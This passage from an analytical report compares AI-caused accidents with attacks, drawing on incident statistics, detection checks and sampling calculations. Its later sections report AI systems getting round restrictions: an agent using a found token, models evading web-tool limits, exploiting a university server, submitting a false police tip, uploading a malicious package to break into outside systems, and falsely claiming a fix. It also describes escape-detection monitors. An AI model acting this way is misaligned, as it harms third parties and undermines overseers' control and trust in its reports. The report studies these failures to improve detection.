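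Attackers also keep trying, and a small chance of success per attempt adds up over many attempts, just as the risk from many patches does. They adapt by searching for what a safeguard misses, so one that stops 99% of ordinary mistakes may stop a much smaller share of attacks. A language model that makes a bad configuration by accident isn't trying to cause harm, but an agent may still look for a way around the check that blocked it in order to finish its task, as the PocketOS agent did when it used a token it had found.

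### How small errors add up to a large theft

Accidents need no motive, money or skill, so they can happen far more often. The oversized database on Azure, for example, cost its developer about $2,370 more than a suitable setup would have. The following calculation is illustrative, and only that excess comes from a real case:

| Assumption | Figure |
|---|---|
| Developers who ask the same model for a small database in a year | 1,000,000 |
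| Share who get an oversized one | 2% |
| Excess cost before each of them notices | $2,370 |
| **Total** | **$47.4 million** |

The total is about what Eisenberg kept from Mango Markets. If the share were 0.1%, the total would be $2.4 million, slightly less than Moonwell's borrowers lost. No evidence shows that the real share is anywhere near 2%. Al Hasan and Biswas found only two reports of agents that ordered too much cloud capacity, though an overcharged developer may never find out why.

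Losses that add up to the same total can differ in severity. A software firm can survive an extra $2,370 bill, but losing most of its savings could ruin a household. On the other hand, a $47 million theft brings in investigators and lawyers, who may recover some of the money, while 20,000 developers with unexpected bills of $2,370 may each treat theirs as a private mistake.

The errors can also arrive together if many firms use the same model. Suppose that 100 lenders each have a 1% chance of a serious configuration error in a given year. In one case the errors are independent. In the other, all the lenders use a model that either makes the error everywhere or nowhere:

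| | Independent errors | One shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures a year | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that ten or more lenders fail in the same year | Less than 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 |

The average harm is the same, but only the shared error is likely to hit a whole industry at once. Real cases would fall between these extremes, since firms use different prompts, checks and model versions. Using several suppliers only partly reduces the risk, because models from different companies sometimes make the same mistake, as with the 104 shared package names in Churilov's test.

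If the model's developer finds a shared error, a single update may prevent it for every customer, whereas 100 separate mistakes need 100 corrections. But incident counts can hide the repetition that would alert the developer. Al Hasan and Biswas removed reports that GitHub maintainers had marked as duplicates, which avoided counting the same incident twice but may also have removed reports from different users who had run into the same fault.

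### Causes of telecom outages

Large collections of incidents show how harm divides between causes, although most of them are not about AI. Naydenov, Rodrigues Carvalho and Taurins (2025), in *Telecom Security Incidents 2024*, cover 188 major incidents that national authorities reported to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. They measure severity in user hours, the number of affected users multiplied by the length of the outage. The last column divides the hours by the number of incidents:

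| Cause | Incidents | User hours lost | User hours per incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failure | 113 | 548 million | 4.8 million |
| Human error | 35 | 402 million | 11.5 million |
| Natural events | 25 | 605 million | 24.2 million |
| Malicious action | 15 | 184 million | 12.3 million |

The average malicious incident was hardly worse than the average human error. Human errors involving a faulty software change or update, which most resemble the mistakes of coding agents, were more than twice as bad, averaging over 26 million user hours. There were only 13 of them, so a few large outages could account for the difference.

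Arson, cut cables and stolen cables account for all 184 million user hours lost to malicious action, so the figures reveal little about cyberattacks. They reveal nothing about AI either, but they do show that careless changes to a widely used network can do as much harm as deliberate damage.

### Causes across other industries

ENISA also publishes data for all the sectors that report to it, including banking, energy and health. These don't identify AI incidents either:

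| Year | Malicious incidents | User hours | System failures | User hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 256 | 12,966 million | 645 | 11,419 million |
| 2023 | 457 | 3,397 million | 625 | 3,492 million |
| 2024 | 466 | 805 million | 753 | 619 million |
| 2025 | 941 | 22 million | 447 | 187 million |

The average malicious incident caused the loss of about twice as many user hours as the average system failure in 2024, but about one-eighteenth as many in 2025. Attacks are unlikely to have become that much milder in a year. A few huge incidents can make up most of an annual total, and the reporting rules also changed. Human error caused 313 incidents in 2025, with 4.9 million user hours lost. An incident with several causes counts in full under each of them, so the categories can't be added together.

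User hours also measure only lost service. If a thief copies a million medical records while the hospital's systems keep running, the theft may count as zero user hours. The measure therefore understates the harm from many attacks, and from silent accidents such as a lender's system overcharging customers without going down.

IBM's annual study covers 602 organisations that suffered a data breach between March 2025 and February 2026, according to the law-firm blog Alston Privacy. Malicious attacks caused 55% of the breaches, human error 23% and IT failures 22%, according to Underhill. Deleting a database without exposing its contents would probably not count as a breach, so the study leaves out much of the harm that coding agents cause. The average breach cost $4.99 million, but Underhill gives no separate averages for the three causes.

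In IBM's study, AI appears mainly as a tool or target of attackers. IBM (2026) found that one in four malicious breaches was AI-enabled, mostly through faked voices or images and AI-written malware. These AI-enabled breaches cost $6 million on average, about $1 million more than the average for all breaches, including accidental ones. The comparison doesn't establish that AI made the attacks more expensive, because malicious breaches without AI may also cost more than the average, and attackers may use AI against richer companies. IBM also sells security products, so it benefits financially from a rising threat.

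### Counts of AI incidents

Counts that do cover AI rely mostly on published reports of harm. Hoffmann concludes that most incidents in a random sample of 200 came from unintentional mechanisms. In 48 others, somebody meant to do harm, but Hoffmann could not tell whether they had built a harmful system or misused an ordinary one. These cases alone make at least 24% of the sample deliberate, and they exclude the deliberate incidents that Hoffmann could classify.

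The severity grades in MIT's AI incident tracker can help compare one incident with another. But they are only ordinal, so adding them up would not show whether accidents or attacks cause more harm in total.

### Are attacks always worse, or do accidents dominate?

Accidents can be as severe as deliberate attacks, or more so. The tampered Amazon extension did no known damage, and the average human error in telecoms led to the loss of almost as many user hours as the average malicious act. Microsoft's accidental outage in November 2026, which the company denies was caused by AI, cost an estimated $7 billion, more than 60 times the amount taken from Mango Markets. Still, a successful attack usually seems to do more damage than an accident involving the same weak point, because the attacker chooses the place and time. Mango Markets and rand-user-agent both fit this pattern.

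Whether accidents dominate depends on what one counts. They clearly outnumber attacks in telecoms, where malicious action caused 8% of major incidents, and probably also among publicly reported AI incidents, but they make up only 45% of the breaches in IBM's data. Even where accidents are more numerous, they may not cause most of the harm. In the EU data for 2022, malicious actions caused about a quarter of the incidents but just over half of the lost user hours. Nobody has published total losses from either accidents or attacks for AI in finance and software.

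### Harm that nobody reports

Both claims also depend on which incidents come to light. Accidents often stay hidden because no alarm goes off, or because the company repairs the damage and has no duty to tell anyone. Attacks stay hidden when the intruder avoids detection or the victim fears for its reputation. An illustrative calculation shows how much this could matter:

| | Reported | Share that gets reported | True number |
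|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 900 | 60% | 1,500 |
| Accidents | 300 | 10% | 3,000 |

The reports would show three attacks for every accident, although there were two accidents for every attack. If the two reporting rates were reversed, the same reports would imply 9,000 attacks and 500 accidents. Total harm would change less than the number of incidents if the unreported incidents were mostly small, but that assumption is weakest for shared model errors, which can cause little harm individually but a lot in total.

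Changes in the law can similarly distort the figures. The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *More attacks, more reporting* (2026) records 635 incident notifications in 2025, nearly 70% more than the year before, and attributes part of the rise to stricter reporting rules. Cyber-related notifications rose by 58% to 556. The rest must have risen much faster, from roughly 20 to 79, so the stricter rules may have increased reporting proportionally more for incidents that were not cyberattacks.

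The same rules may have affected the EU totals for 2025, when malicious incidents overtook system failures. CERT.at (2026), Austria's computer emergency team, called the change "wild" and noted that ENISA's charts did not explain it. It recommended plotting each country's reports by the number of months since the new EU cybersecurity law took effect there, which could help separate a real rise in attacks from a rise in reporting.

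The lead of attacks over accidents is also uncertain because ENISA's data list 473 incidents in 2025 with an unknown cause, about a quarter of all reports. Accidents could outnumber attacks if most of these were system failures or human errors, but the lead of attacks would be much larger if most were undetected break-ins.

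## How accidents and attacks are detected

Security tools look for actions honest users rarely take, such as logging in with a stolen password or uploading known malware. An accident usually begins with an authorised user making an ordinary request, so these tools don't flag it. People notice the accident, if at all, from its result, such as an absurd price, a missing file or a bill that is too high.

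### Signs of an attack

| Where defenders look | Sign of abuse | What they see in an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | Planted instructions to delete data, as in Amazon's Q extension | A developer's request to patch a live service |
| Accounts | An unauthorised agent in a bank customer's account | The engineer's own account |
| Code | A package that matches a list of known malware | A respected library that nobody installed on the server |
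| Access patterns | A stranger who gains privileged access within hours | One routine command, such as `terraform destroy` |

These signs can make an accident look like an attack, and an attack can happen without them. In November 2026, accidental floods of connection attempts made people suspect hackers. The trader at Mango Markets needed no malware because he exploited a price that he had driven up himself.

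Tests of AI agents can also lean heavily towards attacks. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 publicly disclosed events involving agents, including 92 safety failures with no adversary. It compares them with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents, all triggered by an attacker. A company that relied on InjecAgent alone would learn nothing about how its agent behaves without an attacker. The 92 failures can't be used to calculate an accident rate, because the registry also includes laboratory demonstrations and weaknesses that researchers reported before anyone exploited them.

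### An ordinary request with a harmful result

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of an agent asked to fix a database connection that keeps timing out. The agent decides that a firewall is blocking the traffic and opens the database to every computer on the internet (the address range `0.0.0.0/0`). The request is harmless, the agent's role allows it to change firewall rules, and the new rule contains no syntax error. A log would record the change, but only after the database was exposed. An automatic attempt to connect from outside the company would reveal the problem at once.

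An agent can also fail silently without taking any unsafe action, according to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026). Most failures in the paper's test collection were omissions, where the agent stopped, and a list of forbidden commands can't catch these.

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) classifies 53% of 36 public incidents as silent, meaning that they came to light only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. The sample is small and includes the British Post Office's Horizon accounting software, which few people would call AI. The paper more usefully distinguishes failures that no available signal could reveal from failures that a known check would have revealed if anyone had installed it. Bajaj judges that most of the sample's failures in three of six classes were of the second kind.

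### Five checks on results

A limit on values flags or refuses any number outside a set range. A limit on price jumps would have caught Moonwell's $1.12 price and might have hindered the trader at Mango Markets. Neither limit would have flagged GPT-4 Turbo's higher mortgage rates for applicants labelled Black, because every rate was within the normal range. Only paired testing showed the gap.

Reconciliation compares a system's output with a record that the system did not produce. It would have exposed a coding agent's false claim to have restored a configuration file on Cloudflare. It would not have flagged the Lockheed Martin summary that left out a warning, because comparing figures does not reveal a missing caveat. The second record also has to be independent, or it may contain the same error.

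In a gradual release, a company releases a change to a small share of users first, and software reverses it automatically if errors rise. Amazon's shop lost about 6.3 million orders on 5 March 2026 after a faulty production change. If Amazon could have tried the change on 1% of shoppers and the loss had been proportional, it would have lost about 63,000 orders, or fewer with a quick reversal. Microsoft's faulty fix from July would have passed such a trial because it ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

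Spending alerts cost little and work without any analysis of what the agent did. An alert would have flagged the oversized Azure database within days, but not the deletion at DataTalks.Club, because deleted servers cost nothing to run.

In human sampling, a person reads a random selection of outputs. This works well for common errors. In Saturn's test, 57% of the answers to British money questions failed, so a paraplanner who read five at random would have had a better than 98% chance of finding a bad one. Sampling is less useful for rare errors such as the PocketOS deletion, which was a single command among everything the agent did that day. A reviewer who read one command in a hundred would probably have missed it, and even if the sample had included it, the reviewer would have seen it only after the database was gone.

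Except for limits that refuse a bad value, these checks detect harm only after it has started. In a method proposed by He and Yu, several AI reviewers from different model families read an agent's reasons and its planned change before the change takes effect. On 500 invented scenarios, the share of unsafe changes that got through fell from 18.5% with one reviewer to 0.3% with the panel, with a typical delay of one to four seconds. That result excludes ambiguous scenarios, which are probably where real reviewers would struggle most. Both researchers also work on the control system they designed the method for.

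### Why rare errors escape sampling

The formula for the risk from many patches also applies to sampling. If a share p of outputs contains an error, a person who checks n of them at random has a chance of 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ of seeing at least one. To make this chance 95%, the number of checks has to be

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

With one error in 1,000, this is −2.9957 ÷ −0.0010005, or about 2,995 checks. A good shortcut is to divide 3 by the error rate. The last column below assumes two minutes per check:

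| Error rate | Checks for a 95% chance of seeing one | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 1 hour |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 10 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 100 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 1,000 hours |

A lender that reviews 100 of its agent's decisions has only a 9.5% chance of finding an error that occurs once in 1,000. If the agent makes a million decisions a year, about 1,000 of them will be wrong. If the review finds no errors, the lender can conclude with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 3%.

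The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises every error, which is optimistic because silent failures look normal. A reviewer who spots half the errors needs nearly 6,000 checks.

The lender can do much better by choosing what to sample. Suppose all the harmful errors occur when the agent deletes records or moves money, and such actions make up one in 20 of the total. The error rate among them is then one in 50, and 149 checks are enough. This works only if somebody guesses correctly where the errors are.

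### Silent failures in one agent system

A person who reads the output may notice more failures than automated tests do. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) reviews 22 silent failures between April and June 2026 in a personal assistant that Wu built and runs. The assistant carried out about 40 scheduled jobs, such as writing a daily digest, and Wu had protected it with 4,286 software tests and 827 further checks. Nearly all of these passed during most of the incidents. The failures went undetected for between 13 hours and 60 days, and Wu noticed about 70% of them by reading what the assistant sent, for instance when a digest seemed shallow or had not arrived.

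One false report began with a single malformed character:

1. The character, from a web page the assistant had collected, cut a request to a language model short, and the server rejected it with an error message.
2. A faulty script saved that message in the place where the next job expected research notes.
3. The next model had instructions to find trends in the notes. It found error messages from a platform and wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that did not exist.
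4. The assistant sent the analysis to Wu as part of its routine digest.

No step after the first raised an alarm. Wu calls this pattern "fail-plausible" because the error reaches the reader as a believable statement. The most important fix was a one-symbol change to the script that sent error messages to a separate channel.

In the 60-day failure, backups to an external drive were failing because the operating system denied scheduled jobs access to it. The diagnostic tools were also denied access, so they returned empty results, which the system recorded as normal. A nightly test restore like the one Grigorev set up after losing the course database would have exposed the problem within a day.

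Partway through the study, Wu asked whether the checks in place before each of the first 15 incidents could have caught it. None could have caught it fully, though two could have given a partial warning. In 12 of the 15, nobody had thought of that type of problem beforehand. The checks Wu added afterwards would at least partly block 13 of the 15 from recurring. So a company can expect its checks to stop old accidents from happening again, but a long list of passing checks isn't evidence that no new accident is under way.

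Checks can also fail silently. Wu deliberately broke a rule to see whether a check would detect it, and found 67 checks that had run no code for months and therefore always passed. Few companies test their checks this way, though it takes little effort.

The study covers one system on one computer, with an owner who reads its output unusually closely, so the 70% figure may be much lower elsewhere. Software tests caught almost none of the incidents, partly because any problem they caught in time never became a silent failure. Claude, the AI model that helped run the system, also helped write the incident reviews and drafted the paper. The study omits failures that nobody had noticed by June, so the longest may have gone unnoticed for more than 60 days.

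### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, during an automated test, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved killing to a Philadelphia police website. In the test, the model made up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the model's instructions banned logging in, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not ban submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* points out that the page described no suspect.

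Anthropic discovered its AI model's false homicide tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model submitted it, and told the police on 7 October. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* quotes the police as calling the two-month delay "unacceptable". The website had marked the tip as spam, for reasons officials have not explained, so no investigator received it. The spam filter therefore contained the accident but did not reveal it, because nobody had a reason to ask whether an AI had written the message.

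*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) states that no single organisation can see every sign of harm. In this case, the police had the message and Anthropic had the record of the test. To find the accident, either would have had to look closely at something that seemed routine.

The tip is one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Other models ran commands on a university's server through a software flaw, accessed data behind a paywall, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in their web tool. In one test, Haiku was instructed to stop before the final submission of a form, but submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact. It has since cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

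### When a model works around a restriction

Anthropic describes most of these cases as persistence. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) explains this as working around a restriction when the model can't finish its task as given. The case of the expected confirmation page is an ordinary mistake. The university server case is harder to classify, because the model found and exploited a weakness in somebody else's computer although nobody wanted it to.

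More serious cases came from tests of hacking ability. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four in which Claude models got into real outside systems. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the case that most concerns Anthropic, according to SecurityWeek, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI. Fifteen outside parties installed it, and the model used it to enter a security company's systems.

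All of these cases are accidents, because nobody intended the harm. The testers wanted only simulated break-ins. Still, the malicious package left the same traces as a criminal's would have, and a malware scanner would have been right to block it. Filters for abuse usually can't catch accidents, but here one could have. A safeguard has to withstand such a model much as it would an attacker, since both look for a way past it.

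The argument for a separate category is that these cases need a different fix. Better isolation would have kept the hacking tests off the internet, but it would not have changed a model's readiness to get past obstacles. Shah and colleagues use the category of misalignment for systems that knowingly act against their developer's intent, but investigators can seldom establish what a model knew. Claude may have believed that the targets were simulated, and Anthropic thinks that in the police tip case the model was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone. Investigators can usually tell from a model's record whether it met a restriction and got past it. It seems better to keep calling these cases accidents and to note the workaround in every incident report, so that nobody groups them with simple errors such as misplaced decimals.

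The same cases show the limits of searching records for rare events. In a review that began on 23 July, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the break-ins, the earliest from April. The scan had missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. Staff noticed the gap in August while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluator, and found a fourth break-in from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those, finding the same four cases and nothing else as severe. With one transcript per break-in, a random sample would have needed more than half of the 481 million for a 95% chance of including at least one.

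Anthropic now also monitors its own tests with a program that checks for models trying to escape or unexpectedly reaching the internet. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the program blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It works regardless of anyone's intentions, so it could catch an attack as well as an accident. But it would probably have let the police tip through, because that test was supposed to use the web.

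### The cases compared

People noticed harm within minutes when a service stopped or a monitored number jumped, but took weeks or months to notice it when everything kept working. The times below are measured from the faulty action or change to its discovery.

| Case | Who noticed | By what signal | After how long | Could the harm be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub outage, August 2026 | GitHub | Rising error rates | Minutes | Service restored in under eight hours |
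| Moonwell | Its monitoring system | A wrong price | Four minutes at most | Only partly; repayment depended on future revenue |
| PocketOS | The company | Its whole business had stopped | Minutes | Yes, data back after about two days |
| Replit | The customer, Jason Lemkin | The agent confirmed the deletion when asked | Not reported | Yes, data recovered |
| Amazon's Cost Explorer (Kiro) | Not published | Not published | Not published | Service restored after a reported 13 hours |
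| Amazon's shop, 5 March | Shoppers, among others | Failed checkouts | Same day | Service yes, lost orders only partly |
| Amazon Q extension (attack) | Amazon | Suspicious activity | Six days | No known damage |
| Wu's assistant, 22 failures | Mostly its owner | Odd or missing messages | 13 hours to 60 days | Varied |
| False police tip | Anthropic | Not published | 72 days | Little to undo; marked as spam |
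| Microsoft 365 | Microsoft | Servers failed automatic checks | More than three months after the faulty fix | Service yes, postponed operations no |
| Azure database | The developer | A $2,400 bill | Six months | No refund reported |
| Claude's break-in of January 2026 | Anthropic | A gap in an earlier search | About seven months | Not reported |
| Arkansas care hours | The people affected, then a court case | Complaints about lost hours | Not reported | Missed care can't be given later |
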